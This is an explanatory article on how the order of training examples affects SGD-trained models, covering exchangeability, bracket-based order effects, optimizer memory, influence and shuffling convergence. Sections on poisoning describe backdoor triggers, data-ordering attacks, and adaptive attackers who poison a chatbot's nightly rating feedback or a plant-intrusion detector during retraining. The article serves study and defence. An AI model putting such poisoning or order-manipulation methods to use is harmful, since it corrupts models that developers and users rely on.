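# Training data as independent samples or as a sequence, and what the difference gives to poisoning attackers

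## What do i.i.d., exchangeable and sequential mean for training data?

Training data are the examples a machine-learning model learns from, such as labelled photographs, web text and users' ratings of a chatbot's answers. Statistical theory usually treats these examples as independent draws from a single source, which would mean that their order carries no information. In practice, a computer processes a few examples at a time, and each adjustment to the model starts from the result of the previous one. Some systems also keep receiving new training examples while the model is in use. This difference between theory and practice affects accuracy. It also affects security because an attacker may be able to exploit the order and timing of the data as well as their content.

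### How training works

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, its parameters $w$. For each training example $i$, a loss function $f_i(w)$ measures how wrong the model's output is. The aim of training is to find parameters that make the average loss over all $N$ examples small:

$$F(w)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i(w).$$

A sum comes out the same in any order, so this objective contains no trace of the sequence in which anyone stored or read the examples. The usual method of minimising it is another matter. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes the parameters by repeated small steps. At step $t$ the program takes a batch $B_t$, a small group of examples, and works out the gradient of their average loss, which is the direction in which that loss rises fastest. It then moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

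$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,\frac{1}{|B_t|}\sum_{i\in B_t}\nabla f_i(w_t).$$

The learning rate $\eta$ scales the step. An epoch is one full pass through the training set. With 50,000 images and batches of 100, an epoch takes 500 steps. Each gradient depends on $w_t$, the parameters that all the earlier batches have produced, so the order of the batches affects training.

Textbook SGD draws each example at random from the whole set, with replacement, so it may pick one example twice in a row and not pick another for a long time. Most practitioners instead go through the whole set once per epoch, as Liu (2026) describes in *Random Reshuffling Dominates Stochastic Gradient Descent*. Some draw a new random order for each epoch (reshuffling), some draw one random order and reuse it (single shuffling), and some use a fixed, non-random order. The training order is the sequence in which examples or batches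 reach the model.

### Independence and exchangeability

Examples $z_1,\dots,z_N$ are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) if each comes from the same probability distribution $Q$ and tells nothing about the others. In symbols, for any sets $A_1,\dots,A_N$ of possible examples,

$$\Pr(z_i\in A_i\ \text{for every } i)=\prod_{i=1}^{N} Q(A_i).$$

Repeated rolls of one die are the standard case.

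Exchangeability is a weaker condition. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, define a sequence as exchangeable if, for every permutation $\sigma$ of the positions,

$$(z_1,\dots,z_N)\stackrel{d}{=}(z_{\sigma(1)},\dots,z_{\sigma(N)}),$$

where the sign in the middle means that the two sides have the same joint probability distribution. Less formally, the sequence is equally likely to appear in any order. Every i.i.d. sequence is exchangeable. The reason, which Shafer and Vovk (2007), in *A tutorial on conformal prediction*, spell out, is that permuting the factors of the product above leaves the product as it was. The converse fails, and a small urn is enough to see it.

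An urn holds two red and two blue balls, and someone draws all four without putting any back. The first ball is red with probability 1/2. For someone who has not seen the first ball, the second is also red with probability 1/2, because red then red has probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, blue then red has probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and these add up to 1/2. The same is true of the third and fourth draws. Six colour sequences are possible and each has probability 1/6, so reordering a sequence doesn't change its probability, and the draws are exchangeable. But they are not independent, because a first red lowers the chance of a second red to 1/3, and the first three colours determine the fourth.

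An epoch of shuffled training, one example at a time, is like drawing every ball from a very large urn of this kind without replacement. Early in the epoch, one draw barely changes the odds for the next, but by the end the earlier draws determine the last example. The comparison holds only within one epoch. If two examples $a$ and $b$ are reshuffled for each of two epochs, the order $a,b,a,b$ can occur but $a,a,b,b$ cannot, so the run as a whole is not exchangeable.

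Drawing a red ball from the urn makes the next ball less likely to be red. In other exchangeable data, an outcome can make a repeat more likely. In an example from Shafer and Vovk, one of two coins is picked with equal probability and tossed twice. One coin lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Heads-tails and tails-heads both have probability 0.09, so the tosses are exchangeable, but a first head raises the chance of a second from 0.5 to 0.82 because it is evidence about which coin was picked. A batch of labels from a single annotator with unknown habits could have a similar structure.

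If data are exchangeable, a sample's position carries no information about its value. Every position must therefore have the same distribution, but *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) notes that this is not enough to make data exchangeable. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, writes the result down twice, then tosses again and writes the new result down once. Each of the three entries is heads with probability 1/2, but heads-heads-tails can occur and heads-tails-heads cannot. Neighbouring video frames resemble each other because they are dependent in a similar way. Such data are sequential, meaning that reordering them can change their joint probability. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) gives two common causes, drift in the distribution over time and correlation between points that are close in time or space.

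SGD is sequential in a different sense, since its steps build on one another even when the examples are i.i.d.

### Three separate questions

Talk of "i.i.d. training data" tends to run three questions together. How did the examples come about? How did anyone choose their order? And does the learning rule respond to order? Barber and colleagues keep the first and the last of these apart. Their subject is conformal prediction, a method for putting guaranteed error margins around a model's predictions, and the standard guarantee needs two assumptions. The data must be exchangeable, and the algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ that fits the model must treat them symmetrically:

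$$\mathcal{A}(z_{\pi(1)},\dots,z_{\pi(n)})=\mathcal{A}(z_1,\dots,z_n)\quad\text{for every permutation }\pi.$$

Either assumption can fail while the other holds.

Shuffling doesn't change how the examples were produced. Fifty near-copies of one news story are still near-copies in any order. If the world changes after the last example, shuffling the old data does not make them a sample of the new conditions. Barber and colleagues show how such a change can affect predictions, using records of electricity use in Australia. Standard conformal prediction was supposed to produce intervals that contain the true value 90% of the time, but over a substantial period the actual rate fell far below that. Reshuffling the past records would not have made the next month's exchangeable with them.

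What shuffling does settle is how the order arose. Take any fixed collection, however odd its origins, and draw a permutation uniformly at random. All $N!$ orders are now equally likely, and each example has the same chance, $1/N$, of landing in any given position. (If the examples were exchangeable to begin with, the order in the file was already as good as random, and the shuffle adds nothing in this respect.)

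This only works if someone shuffles the data. In PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, the data loader reshuffles at every epoch only if the user turns shuffling on, according to the *torch.utils.data* documentation. For streamed data, the user's own code determines the loading order. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) observe in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* that SGD assumes uniform random sampling, but "in practice this randomness is rarely tested or enforced".

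The learning rule is the part that people overlook most easily. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, use a toy learner that estimates an average by moving part of the way towards each number it receives. Without its optional penalty term, the rule is

$$\theta_{t+1}=(1-\eta)\,\theta_t+\eta\,z_t.$$

An estimate that starts at $\theta=0$ with $\eta=1/2$ ends at 0.5 if the numbers 0 and then 1 arrive, and at 0.25 if they arrive in the opposite order. An ordinary average would give 0.5 both times. If a coin toss decides the order, the expected result is 0.375, but every run ends at either 0.5 or 0.25, depending only on the order.

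The same is true of shuffled training in general. A random order favours no example before it is drawn, but once it is drawn, some particular examples come last, and this may affect the finished model. For randomised algorithms, Barber and colleagues accept symmetry in a distributional sense, which means that the chance of each possible outcome does not depend on how the file was sorted at the start. The coin-toss learner meets this condition. But the condition describes the procedure over many hypothetical runs, and the developer of a large model often has only one.

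Shuffling introduces a dependence between examples that textbook SGD, which samples with replacement, does not have. With replacement, the average over all possible next gradients equals the full gradient $\nabla F(w_t)$, whichever examples came before. Without replacement, the current parameters already reflect the examples used so far in the pass, and the next example has to come from the rest. *Random Shuffling Beats SGD Only After Many Epochs on Ill-Conditioned Problems* (2021) points out that the individual gradients are then no longer unbiased estimates of the full gradient, which makes convergence harder to analyze.

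### Poisoning and backdoors

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) defines poisoning broadly as an attack during the training stage. It reserves the term *data poisoning* for cases in which the adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying examples. The broad definition can also include tampering with how data reach the model. NIST lists control of the source code, including the random number generator, among attackers' capabilities, and ordinary training software uses the random number generator to shuffle the data.

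A perturbation is the change $\delta$ that an attacker makes to an existing example $x$. It is normally bounded, say by $\|\delta\|\le r$, so that $x+\delta$ still looks harmless. The attacker's budget is the number or share of examples they can tamper with and how much they can change each one. This kind of budget can be misleading, because an attacker who only reorders clean examples uses none of it.

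Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything, and monitoring ordinary accuracy usually reveals it. A backdoor is harder to notice because the planted behaviour appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. NIST credits the first backdoor poisoning attack to Gu and colleagues, who in 2017 added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a target class. The classifier learned to associate the patch with that class, and afterwards put any image with the patch into it. The attacker therefore has to alter both the training data and the input to the finished model.

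The usual measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate (ASR):

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{\text{triggered test inputs on which the planted behaviour appears}}{\text{all triggered test inputs}}.$$

Shumailov and colleagues report a figure of this kind, which they call trigger accuracy. It was 99% for a conventional backdoor made with altered images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. This figure needs a baseline, because a clean model may also misclassify some triggered inputs as the target class. It also doesn't measure how the model behaves without the trigger.

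### Static and adaptive attackers

Attackers also differ in when they choose the poison. A static attacker chooses all of it before training begins. An adaptive attacker chooses each piece after seeing how training has gone so far, so the poison at step $t$ can depend on the parameters $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_t$. Bose and colleagues assume that their "dynamic adaptive adversary" can observe the whole history of training. They admit that this may seem unrealistic, but they want to bound the worst case, and they note that outsiders with enough side knowledge can infer hidden parameters from a model's predictions alone.

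A static attacker may know the training algorithm and the clean data, and may have used weeks of computing time to design his poison, but he gets no feedback from the training run. An adaptive attacker does, and because he can always ignore it, he can do at least as much harm as a static attacker with the same budget and otherwise the same knowledge. How much more harm he can do is an empirical question.

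The attacker's budget also takes a different form in a stream. For a stored dataset, it is natural to let the attacker corrupt a fixed fraction of the examples. For a stream, Bose and colleagues instead give each arriving data point a probability $\varepsilon$ of coming from the attacker, to represent a large population of users with a few hostile ones. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, about a hundred of ten thousand data points are poisoned, but the attacker does not control exactly when they arrive.

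### A photograph collection and a stream of feedback

Suppose a laboratory downloads a million labelled photographs and trains a classifier on them, reshuffling them at every epoch. The photographs may be far from i.i.d., because they can include bursts from the same camera and copies of the same picture. But the collection is complete before the first training step, and nothing in it depends on the model. Someone who planted doctored images on the web before the download is therefore a static attacker. If nobody has interfered with the shuffle, the attacker also can't control when the images are used in training.

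Training data are sequential when a developer updates a chatbot every night on that day's user ratings, because Tuesday's ratings respond to answers from a model that Monday's ratings have already changed. The developer can shuffle the ratings within a day but cannot train on Tuesday's ratings before they exist. A hostile user can submit ratings on Monday, check on Tuesday whether the chatbot's answers have shifted, and adjust their next ratings.

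The same setting also arises outside chatbots, as in the detectors of cyberattacks on industrial plants that NIST describes. Operators often retrain these detectors on data from the running plant because its signals drift. An attacker can mimic the signals of corrupted sensors during that retraining, so that the detector later misses the real attack.

If the chatbot's developer saves a year of ratings and trains a new model from scratch on a shuffled copy, the data match the photograph case in their order but not in how they were produced. The ratings still come from people who were responding to successive versions of the model, and a hostile user among them could have chosen his later ratings based on the effects of his earlier ones. He is a static attacker against the new training run, because all his poison is in place when it starts, but he has had a year to practice on earlier versions.

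## Why does the order of examples change the trained model?

Each gradient depends on the steps before it, so a batch can push the model in a slightly different direction depending on when it comes in training. The size of the difference depends on the gradient, $g$, which holds the slope of the loss for each parameter, and on the Hessian, $H$, a table of how fast each slope changes as each parameter moves. With one parameter, the gradient is the slope of a curve and the Hessian is a single number that measures curvature, which is large where the curve bends sharply. If the parameters move by a small amount $d$, the gradient changes by approximately $Hd$.

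### Two steps in two orders

Suppose a model starts at $w_0$ and takes one plain gradient step on batch A and then one on batch B. Let $g_A$, $g_B$, $H_A$ and $H_B$ be the gradients and Hessians of the two losses at the starting point. The first step moves the model by $-\eta g_A$. At the new point, B's gradient is approximately

$$g_B-\eta H_B\,g_A,$$

and the second step subtracts $\eta$ times this. The endpoint is

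$$w_{AB}=w_0-\eta(g_A+g_B)+\eta^2H_B\,g_A+O(\eta^3),$$

where $O(\eta^3)$ stands for a remainder that shrinks at least as fast as the cube of the learning rate. Exchanging the letters gives the endpoint for B then A. The terms in $\eta$ are the same in both, so they cancel on subtraction:

$$w_{AB}-w_{BA}=\eta^2\,(H_B\,g_A-H_A\,g_B)+O(\eta^3).$$

The expression in parentheses is the Lie bracket of the two gradient fields, or "the bracket" for short. *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (Sweeney, 2026) proves the formula for losses whose curvature does not change too abruptly near the starting point. *The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) derives the same Hessian-gradient term and treats it as a channel for information.

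Halving the learning rate halves the length of each step but cuts the gap between the two orders to about a quarter. If A and B depend on separate parameters, the bracket is zero, because moving along A's gradient doesn't change B's gradient.

One parameter is enough for a worked example. Let loss A have curvature 1 and its minimum at 1, and let loss B have curvature 4 and its minimum at −1:

$$f_A(w)=\tfrac12(w-1)^2,\qquad f_B(w)=2(w+1)^2.$$

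Their gradients are $w-1$ and $4(w+1)$. Start at 0 with $\eta=0.1$. A step on A goes from 0 to 0.1, where B's gradient is 4.4, so the step on B ends at 0.1 − 0.44 = −0.34. In the opposite order, the step on B goes from 0 to −0.4, where A's gradient is −1.4, and the step on A ends at −0.4 + 0.14 = −0.26. The difference is −0.08. At the starting point $g_A=-1$ and $g_B=4$, so the formula gives

$$0.1^2\times\bigl(4\times(-1)-1\times4\bigr)=-0.08.$$

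The match is exact because a quadratic has the same curvature everywhere, which leaves no remainder. In this example, the model finishes slightly closer to the minimum of whichever batch comes last.

### From two steps to an epoch

The same expansion works for more steps. Shumailov and colleagues give it for $N$ batches, with every gradient and Hessian taken at the starting point $w_1$:

$$w_{N+1}=w_1-\eta\sum_{j=1}^{N}g_j+\eta^2\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{k<j}H_j\,g_k+O(N^3\eta^3).$$

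The first sum is the same in every order. The double sum has one term for each pair of batches, the later batch's Hessian multiplied by the earlier batch's gradient. If two batches swap order, $H_jg_k$ becomes $H_kg_j$, and the difference is the bracket of that pair. To leading order, the weights produced by any two orders of the same batches therefore differ by $\eta^2$ times the sum of the brackets of all the pairs whose relative order has changed. An epoch of 500 steps has 124,750 pairs. Their contributions add up if the order is arranged so that they point the same way, but on average they largely cancel under random reshuffling.

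The remainder grows with $N^3\eta^3$, so the expansion is only reliable when training is short enough, or the learning rate small enough, that the model hardly leaves the region where the first gradients and Hessians apply. With 500 steps and $\eta=0.1$, $N\eta$ is 50, and there is no reason to expect the second-order term to be accurate. Order still matters in such a run, but the bracket at the start no longer describes its effect.

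### What convexity does and does not fix

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, point out that traditional analyses usually assume that the order of the data makes no difference, which is true for strongly convex losses trained to convergence. A strongly convex loss curves upwards in every direction by at least some fixed amount, so it has a single lowest point. Both strong convexity and convergence are needed. The two losses in the example are strongly convex, but the two orders still ended in different places because training stopped after two steps, before it had converged.

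Because the losses are convex, repeated passes in either order approach the minimum of their average, at −0.6, if the learning rate shrinks towards zero slowly enough. A run that ends after finitely many steps stops short of that minimum, and where it stops depends on the order.

With a constant learning rate, extra passes don't remove the gap and can widen it. In the example, the gap is 0.08 after one pass and about 0.12 after two, and it settles at about 0.17. By then, a model that always sees A before B finishes every pass near −0.74, and one that always sees B first finishes near −0.57, so neither reaches −0.6. According to *Convergence Rate of Incremental Gradient and Newton Methods* (2015), Kohonen proved that when quadratic losses are visited in a fixed cycle with a constant step size, the parameters may settle into a repeating loop like this near the best point. At $\eta=0.01$, the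 permanent gap in the example shrinks to 0.016.

Neural networks have neither advantage. Their losses are not convex, so different orders can lead to different regions of low loss. Wang and colleagues also note that large language models often see each example only once, which leaves training well short of convergence.

### Predicting the better order

The bracket is useful in practice only if it describes real models at the learning rates people use. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile*, checked this on nine language models with between 82 million and 7 billion parameters. They took two training steps in both orders, measured the gap, and compared it with the bracket computed from the same batches. The median ratio of measured to predicted gap was 1.002. But the learning rate at which the gap reached a tenth of the length of the two steps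 combined varied about a thousandfold across models and pairs of tasks, so there is no single learning rate below which order can safely be ignored.

Someone who has to choose an order cares less about the distance between two sets of parameters than about which set performs better on some target data E. To first order, a small change in the parameters alters the target loss by the change multiplied by the target's gradient $g_E$, so

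$$f_E(w_{AB})-f_E(w_{BA})\approx\eta^2\,g_E^{\top}(H_B\,g_A-H_A\,g_B).$$

If the right-hand side is negative, A should come first. For a model with a billion parameters, the Hessian would have $10^{18}$ entries, but the formula uses only the product of the Hessian and a vector. Software can compute that product directly, with about twice as much computation as a gradient takes.

Sweeney tested this rule on Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, using 17 kinds of text such as legal documents, computer code and medical abstracts. Each trial used two kinds as training data and a third as the target. Sweeney computed the score once, before training, then trained in both orders and checked which gave the lower loss on the target. Random guessing would pick the better order half the time.

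| Steps on each dataset | Correct with plain SGD | Correct with AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.0% | – |
| 5 | 94.3% | 47.7% |
| 10 | 89.4% | 51.3% |
| 20 | 81.5% | 57.1% |
| 50 | 65.3% | 46.7% |

With plain SGD, the prediction is very accurate over a few steps and then gets worse, as expected of an expansion around the starting point. A simpler rule, which puts the dataset whose gradient is more closely aligned with the target's last, was right 77.5% of the time at one step, so the curvature terms do improve the prediction. Fine-tuning a different model to follow instructions gave a similar pattern. The prediction's accuracy fell from 98.1% after one step on each dataset to 73.1% after twenty.

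There are two reasons to be careful with these figures. First, most of the language-model tests changed only part of the final layer, which is 1–2% of the parameters. When Sweeney trained parts of eight layers, accuracy was 80.9%. Second, in a preregistered test, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko estimated the bracket on one sample of data, trained in both orders on a second and measured the effects on a third. The bracket failed to predict those effects. The two studies used different tasks and trained different parts of their models, so they don't directly contradict each other, but it is still unclear how well a bracket estimated on some batches applies to new ones.

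The rule fails in a different way with AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models (last column of the table). It is hardly better than guessing at any length tested.

### Optimizers with memory

The derivation above assumed that a step depends only on the current parameters and the current batch. Most optimizers also remember earlier gradients. The simplest kind of memory is momentum, a running average $m$ of past gradients:

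$$m_t=\beta\,m_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\,g_t,\qquad w_t=w_{t-1}-\eta\,m_t.$$

With $\beta=0.9$, a new gradient is weighted by 0.1 in the step where it arrives, 0.09 in the next step, 0.081 in the one after, and so on. AdamW keeps a running average like this one and another of squared gradients, which it uses to scale each parameter's step separately.

Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, shows that this memory raises the order effect from $\eta^2$ to $\eta$. Over a stretch of $K$ steps, the gradient at position $r$ has had time to act with a total weight of

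$$1-\beta^{\,K-r+1}.$$

For 16 steps and $\beta=0.9$, the weight falls from 0.815 for the first gradient to 0.100 for the last. In plain SGD every gradient has a weight of 1, so the terms in $\eta$ cancelled when A and B changed places. With unequal weights they no longer cancel.

With momentum added to the earlier example ($\beta=0.9$, with an empty memory at the start), A then B ends at −0.0214 and B then A at −0.0656, a gap of +0.0442. The unequal weights (0.19 for the first gradient and 0.10 for the second) contribute +0.045 to this gap, and the bracket contributes only −0.0008. The gap has also changed sign, because the first batch now has the larger weight. A rule based on the plain bracket would predict the wrong sign here, which may help to explain the AdamW column. Reducing the learning rate tenfold shrinks the gap about tenfold with momentum and about a hundredfold without it.

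Sweeney measured this scaling on Pythia-1B, an open research model. After some initial training on mathematics and code, Sweeney saved the complete state of the model and optimizer, then replayed 16 batches in many different orders from that state, at several learning rates. The computation was exactly repeatable, so only the order could cause differences within a set of runs. The variance of the outcomes across orders should grow as $\eta^2$ if the effect is proportional to $\eta$, and as $\eta^4$ if it is proportional to $\eta^2$. The measured exponents were 1.83 for AdamW, 2.00 for momentum and 4.00 for plain SGD. In a separate control, Sweeney lengthened the momentum's memory as the learning rate fell, and the effect went back to roughly $\eta^2$, which is good evidence that the memory is responsible.

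The result is about short stretches of training, though. By the end of a run of several hundred steps with $\beta=0.9$, nearly every gradient has acted at almost full strength, and only the last 21 have a weight below 0.9. The unequal weighting from momentum therefore falls mostly on the final batches. (AdamW's average of squared gradients brings in a further dependence on order that the simple formula leaves out.)

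The order of examples can change which training mixture looks better in an ordinary fine-tuning experiment. Sweeney compared two mixtures for Llama-3.2-1B, one with equal parts of mathematics and code and one split 70/30, and trained on each for 512 AdamW steps with 25 different shuffles. At a learning rate of 0.00005, the 70/30 mixture had a lower loss by 0.0016 on average, and the standard deviation between shuffles was 0.0011. When every run on one mixture was compared with every run on the other, the wrong mixture had the lower loss in 16.5% of the 625 pairs. That share rose to 33.0% at twice the learning rate and 43.7% at four times, where the average difference had changed sign.

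So a developer who ran each mixture once could easily have picked the worse one. But the gap between the mixtures was tiny, and a large gap would have shown up under any shuffle. By Sweeney's formula for a standard statistical test, about eight shuffles per mixture would be enough to detect the difference at the lowest learning rate, and about 65 at the middle one. The experiment measured only the total variation between shuffles under AdamW, with no plain-SGD runs for comparison, so it does not show how much of that variation comes from the optimizer's memory.

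### Forgetting as an order effect

A network that learns task A and then task B often gets worse at A, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Benoit Dherin conjectured in 2023 that the bracket might be linked to it. *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (Kwapong, 2026) tested the conjecture on small networks trained with plain SGD to tell apart pairs of image classes, one pair after another. The amount of forgetting was almost the same as the difference in A's loss between the two training orders. Kwapong admits that this is close to true by construction, because a network that learns A last ends near A's optimum, so the difference between the orders is mostly the damage that B does when it comes second.

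It is less obvious that the bracket, which is derived for two steps, should predict damage over several hundred. Kwapong stored the gradient of A and its 20 strongest directions of curvature, discarded A's data, and computed an approximate bracket during the first 20 steps of training on B. Kwapong then measured the rank correlation between the bracket and later forgetting. This correlation is 1 if the bracket puts all the runs in the right order and about 0 if it is useless as a predictor. Kwapong compared the bracket's predictions with those from the penalty in Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC), a standard method that discourages changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks.

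When forgetting was slow and the network had learned A well, the bracket correlated more strongly with forgetting than the EWC penalty did (0.81, 0.70 and 0.76 on three datasets, against 0.58, 0.33 and 0.35). When forgetting was fast, the bracket computed from a stored summary of A did worse than the penalty on two datasets and tied on the third, because the parameters soon moved so far that the summary no longer applied. A bracket recomputed from A's real data still correlated well with forgetting in those cases.

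The bracket did not predict forgetting in a network that had only half learned A, with 78% accuracy; in the slow setting, its correlation with forgetting was −0.12. When A is well learned, its gradient is almost zero, so the damage from training on B depends mainly on A's curvature, which the bracket includes. In the half-learned network, A's gradient was still 94% as large as B's, so training on B could raise A's loss simply by moving the model up that slope, and the bracket has no term for this effect. Kwapong's evidence is also limited by the size of the networks, and in the slow setting, where the bracket did best, the average loss of accuracy was only about one percentage point.

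### When an example counts

The same reasoning applies to a single example. Take one particular training run, with its starting point and its exact sequence of batches. Remove an example $z$ from the step $s$ at which the model used it, replay everything else unchanged, and record how the loss on some test example changes. Wang and colleagues call this change the trajectory-specific leave-one-out influence of $z$, an idea they credit to Hara and colleagues in 2019. For plain SGD it is approximately

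$$\eta_s\;g_{\text{test}}^{\top}\left[\prod_{k=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_kH_k)\right]g_z,$$

where $g_z$ is the example's gradient when the model used it, $g_{\text{test}}$ is the test example's gradient at the end of training, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Each later step multiplies the example's effect by $I-\eta_kH_k$. Where the later batches have positive curvature, and the learning rate is not too large, this wears the effect down.

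In the two-loss example, leaving out A gives −0.40 in either order, because only the step on B remains. A therefore moved the final parameter by 0.06 when it came first and by 0.14 when it came second. The effects differ partly because the step on B undid 40% of A's push when A came first, and partly because A's gradient was larger when the step on B had already moved the model away from A's minimum.

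Older methods known as influence functions use only the finished model, so they give two identical copies of an example the same score even if one appeared at the start of training and the other at the end. Wang and colleagues tested both their approximation and influence functions by retraining a small digit classifier many times, each time leaving out one example but otherwise keeping the batches in the same order. Their approximation ranked the examples much as retraining did, whereas the influence function's scores correlated only very weakly with the real effects.

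They then applied the method to Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, and found three phases. Batches from a very brief period at the start had a large influence on the final model, partly because gradients are large then and shrink quickly afterwards. Batches from the long stretch that followed had little influence, because the model learned similar things from later text. Influence then rose gradually for the rest of training.

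These scores are estimates, and the formula behind them assumes plain SGD. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy the scores lose when the model is trained with AdamW instead. On the language model GPT-2, the SGD formula's rank correlation with the true effects was 0.43 at one typical setting, and a version that accounts for AdamW's memory of past gradients raised it to 0.83. Even the corrected version got worse as the learning rate rose and as more steps followed the example, so estimates are least certain for early examples in a long run. On a small digit classifier, its correlation was 0.79 at the lowest learning rate tested and 0.21 at the highest.

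Wang and colleagues found better support for the three phases by changing the training itself. They picked batches for Pythia-410M whose gradients agreed with those of a validation sample, and varied when in training they did this. Picking batches this way only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked almost as well as doing it throughout. Doing it only in the opening phase, which is less than 4% of training, gave about half of the improvement.

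## What does shuffling guarantee, and what does it leave open?

A uniform shuffle gives every example the same chance of appearing at a point in training where it has a large influence. But the usual theoretical argument for random order is that the gradient of a random batch should on average equal the gradient over the whole training set, so that the errors of single steps don't all point in the same direction. This is exactly true when sampling with replacement, but only approximately true within a shuffled epoch.

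### When a batch gradient is unbiased

Suppose that at each step the program picks one of the $N$ examples with probability $1/N$ each, regardless of its earlier picks. If the model is at $w_t$ and the pick is example $i_t$, the expected gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla f_{i_t}(w_t)\mid w_t\bigr]=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac1N\,\nabla f_i(w_t)=\nabla F(w_t).$$

An estimate with this property is unbiased. Shumailov and colleagues give the same derivation for batches, and add that any one batch can still be very far from the average. The derivation requires the next draw to be independent of $w_t$, which is not true within a shuffled epoch.

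The two losses from the previous section show the effect. Their gradients are $w-1$ for A and $4(w+1)$ for B, so the full gradient is $(5w+3)/2$. At the starting point 0, the first draw gives −1 or 4, which average to the full gradient of 1.5. With $\eta=0.1$, a first step on A leads to 0.1, leaving only B to draw. B's gradient there is 4.4, but the full gradient is 1.75. A first step on B leads to −0.4, where A's gradient is −1.4 and the full gradient is 0.5. Averaged over both possible orders, the second gradient is 1.5 and the full gradient is 1.125, so averaging does not remove the bias. If we sampled with replacement, the second gradient would also average 1.125.

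*How Good is SGD with Random Shuffling?* (Safran and Shamir, 2019) traces part of the error of shuffled training to this bias, which shrinks in proportion to the learning rate. Shuffling also has the advantage that, at any fixed $w$, the $N$ gradients of an epoch add up to exactly $N\nabla F(w)$, whereas $N$ draws with replacement miss about 37% of a large training set and repeat some of the other examples.

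A single pass through i.i.d. examples is a special case because the program uses each example only once, so the next example is independent of $w_t$. Its gradient is then an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the average loss over the data distribution, rather than over the training set.

### How fast shuffled training converges

Theorists usually compare training orders by how quickly $F(w)$ approaches its minimum on smooth, strongly convex problems. Here, smooth means that no individual loss has curvature above some limit $L$. *Incremental Gradient Descent with Small Epoch Counts is Surprisingly Slow* (Kim, Cha and Yun, 2025) summarises the known rates after $K$ epochs. The last column below evaluates these rates for 50,000 examples and 100 epochs. It omits constants and logarithms, so it is only a rough guide to the ratios.

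| Order | Error shrinks like | With $N=50{,}000$, $K=100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling with replacement | $1/(NK)$ | $2\times10^{-7}$ |
| Reshuffling each epoch | $1/(NK^2)$ | $2\times10^{-9}$ |
| Worst fixed order | $1/K^2$ | $10^{-4}$ |

A bad fixed order can therefore be worse than reshuffling by a factor of $N$. But the $1/K^2$ bound covers every order, including one that changes between epochs. So on these problems, an attacker who controlled the order could slow training badly but couldn't stop it from converging, as long as each epoch used every example once and the learning rate was small enough.

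The rates for reshuffling and for the worst fixed order hold only after many epochs. The proofs treat a whole epoch as one approximate step on the full gradient, which works only if the parameters don't move far within an epoch. This requires a small learning rate, so training needs many epochs to make enough progress. The number of epochs depends on the condition number $\kappa=L/\mu$, where $\mu$ is the smallest curvature of $F$ in any direction. When $\kappa$ is large, the loss is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others.

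*Tighter Lower Bounds for Shuffling SGD* (Cha, Lee and Yun, 2023) shows that better proofs could not remove this limit in general. When $K$ is below a threshold proportional to $\kappa$, on some problems reshuffling does no better than order $1/(NK)$, the rate for sampling with replacement. Kim and colleagues point out that neural networks usually have a large $\kappa$ and that large language models train for few epochs.

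A fixed order can do much more harm in this range. For the case where some individual losses are not convex but their average is, Kim and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error that grows roughly like $e^{\kappa/2K}$ when $N$ is large. That factor is about 22,000 when the condition number $\kappa$ is 20 times the number of epochs $K$. They also prove that when all the losses are strongly convex, some order repeated every epoch beats sampling with replacement, but the proof doesn't give a practical way to find that order.

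Liu (2026), in *Random Reshuffling for Smooth Convex Optimization*, removes both the need for many epochs and the need for strong convexity. Let $D$ be the distance from the starting point to the minimum, and $\sigma_\star^2$ the variance of the individual gradients at the minimum. For learning rates up to $1/L$, the worst-case error is, up to constant factors,

$$\frac{D^2}{\eta NK}+\eta\,\sigma_\star^2\ \text{ with replacement},\qquad \frac{D^2}{\eta NK}+\min(1,\eta NL)\,\eta\,\sigma_\star^2\ \text{ with reshuffling}.$$

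The first term is what remains of the initial distance and the second is the noise from using single examples. Reshuffling never makes the noise term larger, and makes it smaller when $\eta$ is below $1/(NL)$. With 50,000 examples and $L=1$, that means a learning rate below 0.00002. At $\eta=0.1$ the two bounds are identical. At ordinary learning rates, the theorem therefore guarantees only that reshuffling is no worse than sampling with replacement.

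The comparison is between worst cases, and it uses the average of the parameters over the run, not their final values. On a particular problem, sampling with replacement can do better than reshuffling. Liu discusses an example De Sa constructed in 2020, with four losses in three dimensions, where sampling with replacement eventually reaches the minimum exactly and reshuffling never does.

### Orders that beat random ones

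Rajput, Lee and Papailiopoulos (2021) show in *Permutation-Based SGD* that how much an order can improve on random depends heavily on the problem. For strongly convex losses with one parameter and smoothly changing curvature, some orders make the error shrink exponentially with the number of epochs, $K$. With more parameters, there are problems where no order achieves this. They also construct an average of two quadratics, one of them not convex, on which no order beats $1/K^2$. Random order is as good as any there, but the example has only two losses, so it doesn't show how the best rate depends on the number of losses, $N$.

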